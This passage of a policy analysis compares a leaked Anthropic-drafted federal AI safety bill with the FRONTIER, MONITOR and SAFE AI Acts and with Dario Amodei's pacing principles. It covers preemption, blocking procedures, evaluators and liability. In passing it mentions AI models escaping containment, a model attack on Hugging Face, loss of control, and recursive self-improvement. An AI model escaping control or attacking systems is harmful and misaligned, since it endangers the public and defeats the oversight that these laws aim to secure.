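There is a reasonable argument for limiting Commerce's discretion, because rulemaking can weaken a law as well as strengthen it, and an administration that disliked a particular evaluator could write standards to exclude it. Anthropic, which had spent much of 2026 in dispute with the executive branch, had reason to worry about this. But Congress could reduce the risk without withholding the power altogether. It could let Commerce raise the minimum standards but never lower them, subject to court review. It could also let preemption expire, as the Obernolte and Trahan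 discussion draft would have done after three years, so that states could legislate again if the federal rules had fallen behind.

### Anthropic's case for overriding the states

Cimino argues that preemption should be part of a trade in which states give up some authority and the country gets a policy that is "generally stronger and broader" than the states could achieve separately. He said any preemption should be "scalpel-like", and that common federal standards make sense for incident reports and public disclosure of testing.

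Incident reporting is his best example. A developer whose model escapes on a Monday might have to report to New York by Thursday and to California within 15 days, under each state's own definition of an incident. Its staff would have to work out which rules applied while still trying to contain the model. A single federal report would spare them this, and the public would lose little as long as Commerce passed it on to the states.

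SB 53 already offers a way to reduce the duplication without preemption. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply with the federal rule instead. The state decides whether the federal rule meets that standard, and it can withdraw the designation if the rule gets weaker.

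Cimino offered nuclear power and high-risk medical devices as precedents. In both fields Congress restricted state safety rules, but it also gave a federal agency far more power than Commerce would have under the draft:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes safety standards, licenses reactors before they operate, and can order one to shut down immediately.
- The Food and Drug Administration reviews high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. The Supreme Court noted in 2008 that this took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. The agency can also exempt a stricter state rule from preemption.

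Precedents in these fields show that preemption can be reasonable, but Congress has usually replaced state safety rules with a federal regulator, standards and a licensing system. Under the draft, the department could not set standards for evaluators or models, and it would have to persuade a judge before stopping anything.

The draft compares better on liability. In the same 2008 case, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient from suing its manufacturer under state law. In a 1984 nuclear case, the Court had allowed a jury to award punitive damages against a company under state law for plutonium contamination. As Cimino describes it, the draft is closer to the nuclear rule, which is more generous to victims.

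### Does the draft meet Anthropic's own condition?

In June, Anthropic said it would support preempting state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, and that any preemption should be "surgical". Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, contrasted this position with President Trump's call for Congress to override state rules on AI.

The draft comes fairly close to being surgical. It lists the subjects it would take over, leaves the others alone and resolves doubts in favour of the states. The main exception is the bar on state suspensions, which would apply even to dangers that Commerce could do nothing about. Evaluation is also a problem, because the framework named the licensing of evaluators as something Congress might take over from the states, but the draft would take over the subject without creating any licences.

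The draft fails on strength because it omits the evaluator standards that the framework proposed and requires imminence for every blocking order, not just for emergency measures.

Anthropic's framework let policymakers begin with a lighter version of the blocking power and strengthen it later, but a lighter version would not meet the company's condition for preemption. Congress could start with a light law and leave state laws in place, or pass a strong law and override them. The draft instead pairs a light law with preemption and gives Commerce no way to strengthen it. In December, Dario Amodei said the team had gone beyond its intended task in writing the text, according to EconoTimes.

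Cimino's other argument is that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing a law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He is probably right. The president wants preemption, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill that added federal duties on top of every state law would struggle to get them. Supporters of a federal safety law will probably have to make some concession.

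How much they should offer depends on what happens if the bill fails. Without a federal law, the three state laws remain, other states can go further, and Commerce has no new power to block a model. Bullock (2026) weighed the same kind of trade in *Congress Should Do Something*, his July assessment of the Great American AI Act. He called the act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption of state laws made it, as written, worse than no bill. Anthropic's draft would preempt less state law but also offers less in return.

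## How does it compare with the bills before Congress?

In October, Hashim called the leaked draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, referring to the version that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Trahan has since revised that bill, and two more bills have appeared.

### The FRONTIER Act from June to December

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of 4 June. Bullock counted 45 sections in that draft, some on subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as school lessons about AI. Its safety provisions centred on licensed outside auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have overseen them with a budget of $100 million a year. Bullock's list of the main safety provisions includes no power to block a model. He also warned that a developer could hire an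 auditor, open its records to them and then do little about their advice.

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They had made several changes since June:

- The Secretary of Commerce gained the power to suspend a model by emergency order.
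- Preemption shrank from state laws on AI development in general to three subjects, but it no longer expired after three years.
- Only harm from a single incident now counted as catastrophic, a limit that the Future of Privacy Forum had found missing from the June draft.
- The section protecting whistleblowers disappeared, although Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the loss of the whistleblower section and to the remaining preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The July bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to Commerce confidentially, but an employee who did so would have no new protection against dismissal.

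Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision leaves stronger state laws in force and sets no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Obernolte has not put his name to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The July version, H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had pressed for a markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) that month. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027,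 and any bill not passed by then lapses.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stricter proposals followed in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the leaked draft, by contrast, a model could stay on sale until Commerce persuaded a judge to suspend it. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

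Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Nobody has introduced it, so it has no more legal standing than Anthropic's text, but it has named sponsors. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

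The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. The victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could then rely on a federal rule written for that situation instead of general state law.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Most of the July FRONTIER Act would have started sooner. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up incident reporting, and existing large developers would have had a year to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors to check that they followed them. Only the assessments by licensed evaluators might have started later than 18 months. Commerce would have had 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have had a year after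 the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. If that licence came three months after the rules, a developer could have taken 21 months to hire one.

### The proposals side by side

A dash in the table marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not describe.

| | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
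| Regulator | Commerce Department | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce |
| Who evaluates, and under what standards | Registered evaluators, no official standards | Licensed evaluators, under Commerce rules | Independent evaluators, no binding federal safety standards | Independent evaluators; standards: — | Government staff, using government safety standards |
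| Who can block a model, and how | A judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | The government; procedure: — | The government, by refusing approval | Secretary of Commerce, before release or by emergency order |
| Preemption | State rules on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation; state suspensions for catastrophic risk | State rules on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
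| Liability | State common law survives | General state law survives, but licensed evaluators are mostly immune | — | — | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
| Power to update the rules | Congress only | Commerce, but it can only raise the coverage thresholds | — | — | Government sets standards and can limit growth in capabilities |

The most important differences are in who decides first when a model looks dangerous, who sets standards for evaluators, and what states can still do.

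### Who decides first

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, which is close to what Mowshowitz wants. The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides the process into two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger leaves no time. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, which must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
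2. **Final order.** After making a full written finding, the Secretary can suspend the model for another 90 days, and can renew the order if a new finding shows that the danger remains.

The developer could challenge the suspension in court only after the final order, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. The judge could then overturn the order only if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Judges applying this test ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. Under the leaked draft, a judge would decide the whole question afresh before any suspension.

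In the earlier example of a model that can take over water-treatment plants, the evaluator reports the danger on 9 March. The July bill would let the Secretary suspend the model that day, while the leaked draft would leave it on sale until about 13 April unless a judge granted a temporary restraining order.

The July bill also covers more kinds of danger than the leaked draft. It uses the same casualty and damage figures, but its list of causes includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and theft. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under that definition, a model that can already help someone make a pathogen arguably presents an imminent risk even if nobody knows of a plot, a case the leaked draft might not cover.

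But the July bill gives developers much less protection against a hostile official. The developer in the water-treatment example could lose $900 million to a provisional order before any judge considered the evidence, and the official who heard its objections would answer to the Secretary. The bill does require the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, and it forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. After what happened to Anthropic in June, the company would understandably want more protection than that.

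Both texts would stop other federal officials from suspending models, so this part of the leaked draft does not make it weaker than the July bill. The July clause is clearer because it binds the President as well as the agencies and covers any action whose "purpose or effect" is to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the leaked draft, officials could still try to use export controls for that reason. Under the July bill they could not, though they might give a different reason, such as a lesser threat to national security.

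### Standards for evaluators

Under the July bill, Commerce would license an evaluator only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. It would also have to do so if a model the evaluator had assessed proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

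That exception gives evaluators a reason to report problems. An evaluator that missed a serious problem could lose its whole business, while one that reported it would keep its licence even if the developer ignored the problem. Developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, so evaluators would still be under pressure to be lenient, but leniency would carry a risk that the leaked draft does not create. Evaluators would send their reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time, and Commerce could order an extra assessment whenever it wanted to check a result.

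The July bill weakens this discipline by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue an evaluator that had carelessly passed the model involved. The leaked draft keeps state common law on liability, so the company could try to sue.

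The standard evaluators would apply under the July bill, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", is also less strict than it sounds. A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion, could pass if its expected benefits were worth $11 billion. The leaked draft has no standard, but a developer with a popular product might find the July bill's easy to meet.

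The July bill itself also doesn't require developers to follow an evaluator's advice. A developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and can be fined for failing to answer. Commerce would have to specify in its licensing rules when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of Bullock's objection to the June draft would depend on those rules.

In October, Hashim faulted Anthropic for never letting Commerce define a safe model. That is a weaker point of contrast with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which also has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim's own publication. Outside checks may arrive before Congress passes any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

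### What the states could still do

The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft are much alike on preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists three state laws that the July bill targets, and Anthropic's draft would override the same three. A critic who rejects the draft for displacing those laws has the same reason to reject the July bill.

But the July bill would leave states more power to enforce the rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and evaluators' findings, and could sue a developer that broke the federal disclosure or evaluation rules. Unlike the leaked draft, the bill would not bar state suspensions. A state could still use general public nuisance law to ask a judge to stop a model that was about to help someone release nerve gas.

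One problem with the July bill is that its duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while its preemption protects developers of any AI model. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and no state could impose one.

The three current proposals avoid this problem by letting states keep stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The approach has won little Republican support so far. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three, and Obernolte, who backed the July bill, has not yet signed on to the revision. That fits Cimino's argument that many members will not accept new federal rules unless Congress also limits the states.

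### Where the leaked draft is stronger

The leaked draft's largest advantage over the July FRONTIER Act is that it covers more models, because its training-compute threshold is a tenth as high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the July bill's emergency orders could not have stopped them directly, however dangerous they were. Commerce could not have fixed this, because the July bill lets it raise the threshold but never lower it, even as algorithms improve.

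The July bill would also require assessments by licensed evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller companies would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The leaked draft's upper tier starts at $500 million in revenue.

Hashim credits the leaked draft with improvements in three other areas, and the July text shows how much room there was for them:

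- **Company security.** Under the July bill, large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they protect model weights, and Commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. The bill itself contains no detailed security rules.
- **Containment failure.** Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so the July bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But it has no separate rules for preventing escapes. Subramanyam wanted to add containment language after that attack, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.
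- **Automated AI research.** The July bill never mentions it. Large developers would normally send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, but they would not have to report how much of their research AI was doing.

The leaked draft also protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not. Most of the draft's advantages help the government learn about a danger or help a company prevent one. Once a dangerous model is in use, they help less, and the July bill's emergency orders would be far quicker for any model above its threshold. Hashim's verdict is therefore right about the power to act and the quality of evaluation, but wrong about the range of models covered.

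The SAFE AI Act now goes further than Anthropic's draft on automated research. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, whereas the leaked draft does not appear to make such research grounds for stopping a model.

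## What did Anthropic say it would change, and has it done so?

Anthropic promised in October to rewrite the draft's preemption language, but no rewritten text was public by 8 December 2026. By then, Dario Amodei had moved further from the draft than that promise required, but he did so in an essay and a post on X, neither of which included legislative wording.

### What Cimino promised in October

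Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the critics on X within days of Politico's report. "We plan to update our discussion language on preemption," he wrote in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, so that it would "better match the intentions" of the June framework. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic also told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption language, which it called "not precise enough".

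Cimino wanted the new wording to make clearer that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators and "a lab's capacity to shut down a model".

The change on evaluator standards could matter a good deal, because the leaked draft sets none. If California could set its own standards, it might require evaluators to disclose who funds them or to show experience with frontier models, and developers based there could no longer hire a firm that didn't meet those requirements. People elsewhere would benefit too, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state. But states might set conflicting standards.

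Under the promise about shutting models down, a state could, for example, require a developer to keep a tested way of taking a model offline within an hour. But Cimino did not offer to remove the draft's bar on state suspensions, so California could make sure a developer was able to withdraw a dangerous model but would have no power to order the withdrawal.

He did not commit Anthropic to changing the blocking procedure. He acknowledged the complaint that the draft puts "too high a burden of proof on Commerce", defended the need for a meaningful standard, and said Anthropic looked forward to "continuing the dialogue". He went slightly further on the risk figures, writing that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be "as strong as it can be". That suggests lower thresholds, but he gave no figure or date. On updating the law, Hashim reports only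 that Cimino expected future policy proposals to deal with some of the draft's other problems.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic might address particular complaints "on the margin" without admitting what was wrong with the draft as a whole. Cimino had written that, since 2024, the company had wanted Congress to override state safety law only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not meet that standard. Narrower preemption would not settle that disagreement, because a bill that overrode any state safety rules would still need stronger federal rules to meet Anthropic's own condition. Cimino made no promise about the federal rules.

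### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive then offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He published it on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). An earlier essay, from 12 September, had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Cimino had said its ideas were too new to be included in the draft.

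The outline has five elements and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*.

**Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model when it starts training the model and again when it starts using it internally. The assessments would cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), monitoring and security. Companies would also have to tell the public about serious incidents. Under the leaked draft, outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days, whatever the company was doing. Amodei ties the company's own assessments to when new dangers can appear, so the company would still have to examine a powerful model that staff began using a week after the evaluators left.

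**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test the models as well. Licensing would address Charlie Bullock's complaint about lenient evaluators, and would do so nationwide, which state standards might not.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and even training that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That phrase does not require the danger to be imminent or to threaten more than 50 people, so a model that gives expert help with a pathogen could meet that standard even if nobody knew of an attacker.

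"Unacceptable" is vague and leaves more to an official's judgment than a number would. Amodei therefore adds that the decision should follow "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would fit a hearing inside the Commerce Department with court review afterwards, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It might also fit a system in which officials have to go to court first. This part of the outline therefore leaves the main dispute about blocking unresolved, because the choice between the two systems determines whether a dangerous model stays on sale while the case is argued.

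Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still prefers a flawed government decision to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products on the public's behalf.

**Embedded evaluators** would be outsiders who work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has. They would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and whether they worked as the company described. Parekh notes that Amodei modelled the idea on bank supervision. An evaluator who is there every week could notice that staff had stopped following a safety procedure, while one who visits every six months might see only the written version. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. However, a company that picked its own evaluators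 could choose undemanding ones.

The **speed limit** deals with recursive self-improvement, which the draft does not appear to treat as grounds for stopping a model. Amodei describes a range of activities, from routine jobs companies already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data, to future models that might build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt the latter.

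To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. If the law counted from the end of training, a model finished on 1 March could not be used in that research until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May under the longer limit. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. That would give officials some power to tighten the rules without a new act of Congress, a power the leaked draft never gives them.

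The limit would become more restrictive as development sped up. If a company trained a significantly better model every six months, a 60-day wait would take up about a third of each cycle. If it trained one every two months, the wait would fill the whole cycle, and each model would become available for research just as its successor was finished. Researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so progress would be delayed by less than the full wait.

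Lifland's group tried to estimate the effect. The group assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Under those assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges. The real effect could be smaller if companies split a large improvement into several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

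**Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. For example, if a new model could break into well-defended networks, its developer might have to show better protection for the model's weights and better filters against misuse before deploying it. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check because officials can count chips and hours, whereas they would have to argue about whether a safeguard matches a capability.

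### What the principles say about state law

Amodei went well beyond Cimino on preemption. Cimino had promised clearer exceptions to a federal ceiling, but Amodei wrote that, given the urgency, "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and "states should be free to go further in most areas". Under Amodei's principle, a state could keep its incident reporting rules and add stricter requirements, such as the independent evaluations that Massachusetts legislators are considering.

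The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, and Amodei does not name any clause of the leaked draft in his outline that he would delete. A single federal form for incident reports would fit the principle. The bar on state suspensions would be much harder to defend, because it stops states from going further on the most serious dangers.

He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The leaked draft already keeps state common law on liability, so he was restating a position. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both liability and preemption. He would let Congress override states on matters such as content labelling and deepfakes, but allow only the narrowest preemption for frontier safety.

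### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Amodei announced several measures that do not depend on Congress:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.
- The company delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
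- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them when it liked. They show that he was willing to accept some disadvantage before a law required it. He wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

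Critics found the steps small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Six successive generations of Claude would add up to only 84 days of waiting. Lifland was more positive about the 14-day wait, calling it "non-negligible". He estimates that if Anthropic kept following the rule, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He also estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

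The voluntary wait is also less than a quarter of the 60 days Amodei wants as the legal minimum. A company has some excuse for waiting less time on its own than it would accept as a rule for everyone, because its competitors don't have to wait too.

### Amodei's account of the leaked draft

The essay set out what Amodei wanted next. He explained the draft bill about a week later, around 7 December, in a long post on X that 凤凰网科技 published in Chinese translation.

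凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) reports that Bullock credited Anthropic's leaders with saying sensible things about frontier safety legislation, but thought it was time to judge the company by its actions. In his reply, Amodei thanked Bullock and his colleagues for their work but strongly disagreed. He wrote that Anthropic would support the five elements of the essay, with federal law mainly as a floor, and that this would soon become clear.

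By his account, some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its June framework into formal language. He told the team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious about the framework and not using it only for public display. The text was supposed to follow the framework strictly. He also thought federal legislation might, for the first time, offer something better than preemption alone.

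He saw the framework as one part of a 2027 law to which many members of Congress would contribute, not as a complete proposal, a first draft, or even an opening position for negotiations. The policy team was working separately on legal language for the September essay. That work took longer because the ideas were new even inside AI companies.

Amodei admitted two mistakes and said both were ultimately his responsibility. The first was making the language look like a whole bill, since anyone who saw a leaked copy would naturally read it as one. The second was making the text too broad on preemption.

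Amodei added that he had never read the draft because the company was not making a major effort to pass a bill. For such an effort, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks with members of Congress in Washington, and probably presented the text in public. EconoTimes reported that the team had gone beyond its intended task, but in the translated post Amodei says he approved the work and criticises how the team carried it out.

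Anthropic's chief executive gave California's SB 1047 as his example of a serious effort. In 2024 he worked on it for many hours a day for several weeks. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. The comparison supports his claim that the leaked draft was a minor project for him, but it does less to excuse him. Congressional staff had no way of knowing that he hadn't read the text his company was giving them, and they could have put its wording into a bill.

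He said he was not sure that Anthropic would draft any new legislative language. He thought an informal framework might work better, with members of Congress taking what they wanted from it for their own bills. He wrote that the company would definitely have some framework containing the essay's ideas, and that it would support state and federal bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they fit that framework.

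凤凰网 reports that the post drew almost 1.9 million views and a lot of anger. Many people replied asking why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, listed six steps by which an industry captures its regulator, starting with chief executives drafting the rules for their own companies. He placed AI at about the third step. His fourth step, in which regulators gain wide discretion, doesn't describe the leaked draft well, because the draft would give Commerce very little discretion. 凤凰网 mentions no reply from Bullock.

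### Did Anthropic's advocacy match its public position?

Amodei's largest claim was that Anthropic has always advocated exactly what its framework and essays propose, with no difference between them.

Some of the record supports him. He says that after California passed SB 53, the company worked for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in the Illinois law. The PYMNTS report on Massachusetts independently supports part of this. The request for bill text also followed naturally from the June framework, which Amodei had introduced as "a legislative proposal on frontier model testing". Making the government go to court was one of the framework's options for blocking a model, so choosing it was not in itself a retreat.

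The draft is the exception, because it fell short of the framework on evaluator standards, imminence and automated AI research, and did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law. Cimino said some ideas were too new, but that does not explain these differences, because the June paper had already dealt with all of them. Amodei's admission about preemption alone disproves the claim that there was no difference, at least if "advocacy" includes text that Anthropic gave to congressional offices. He can still fairly say that he intended the two to match, but he had not read the draft, so he could not have noticed that they did not.

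Amodei's description of the text as less than a first draft is also hard to reconcile with what the company said when it leaked. "This bill represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework," a spokesperson told Politico, according to Bot Mutiny. In the quoted words, the spokesperson called the text a bill and did not say it was partial or mistaken. That statement came before most of the criticism, so it is better evidence than the December post of how Anthropic wanted people to see the draft at the time. The draft's unfinished state does support Amodei's description to some extent.

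Amodei objected that critics were treating the draft as a large part of Anthropic's policy work. It probably took up little of his time, but if Congress had passed it, it would have overridden most of SB 53 and the main duties in the Illinois law, both of which he cited as evidence of the company's good record.

None of this shows that Anthropic deliberately told Congress one thing and the public another. Hurried staff might have produced the same differences by borrowing California's definitions and writing the preemption clause too loosely. The imminence requirement is harder to explain that way, because whoever wrote the draft had to add it to California's definition.

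### Where each provision stands

Anthropic circulated the original draft privately, so it could have given offices a corrected version without announcing it. Amodei's doubts about drafting new language make that unlikely, and they also weaken Cimino's promise, which was specifically to update the language. The company now supports a bigger change on preemption than Cimino offered, but it has written less of that change into legal language than he said it would.

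A set of principles is harder to check than a clause because it can fit very different bills. "Primarily a floor" could describe a bill that overrides state law only on duplicate incident reports, or one that also keeps the bar on state suspensions. Anthropic could clarify this without writing a new bill by saying which clauses it would accept in other people's bills. The SAFE AI Act would be a good test because much of it is close to Amodei's principles, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders, and Amodei's December post defended making officials justify themselves, for example to a court.

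The table is current as of 8 December. A dash means that neither the October statement nor Amodei's later writing, as quoted or translated in the sources above, includes a specific change on that point.

| Provision | Leaked draft | Cimino, October | Amodei, from 30 November | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State safety rules | Overrides rules on disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation | Will update the wording | Too broad; federal law should be mainly a floor | Change promised, no text public |
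| State standards for evaluators | Overridden | States should keep an important role | States free to go further "in most areas" | Change promised, no text public |
| State power over shutdown | No state suspensions for catastrophic risk | States may regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model | — | Promise covers the capacity, not the power to order a suspension |
| Blocking procedure | Commerce must persuade a court, which decides "without deference" | Open to dialogue | "Well-defined administrative process"; defends court control | No change promised |
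| Costs the judge considers | Harm from an order "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public" | — | — | No change promised |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Probably time to re-evaluate" | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Open to change, no new figures |
| Timing of the danger | "Imminent enumerated risk" | — | No mention of imminence in the blocking principle | Different principle, no text public |
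| Evaluators | Register with Commerce; pay "not contingent on the evaluations' results" | State role in standards | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Outlined, no text public |
| Automated AI research | Apparently no ground for blocking | Pacing ideas too new to include | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Outlined; Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Other federal bodies | No other "department, agency, or officer" may suspend a model | Export controls and national security powers remain | — | No change promised |
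| Updating the rules | Only Congress can tighten them | Left to future proposals | An agency could lengthen the waiting period | No general power promised |
| Liability | State common law survives | Keep it | Keep it; compliance should be no shield | No change needed |
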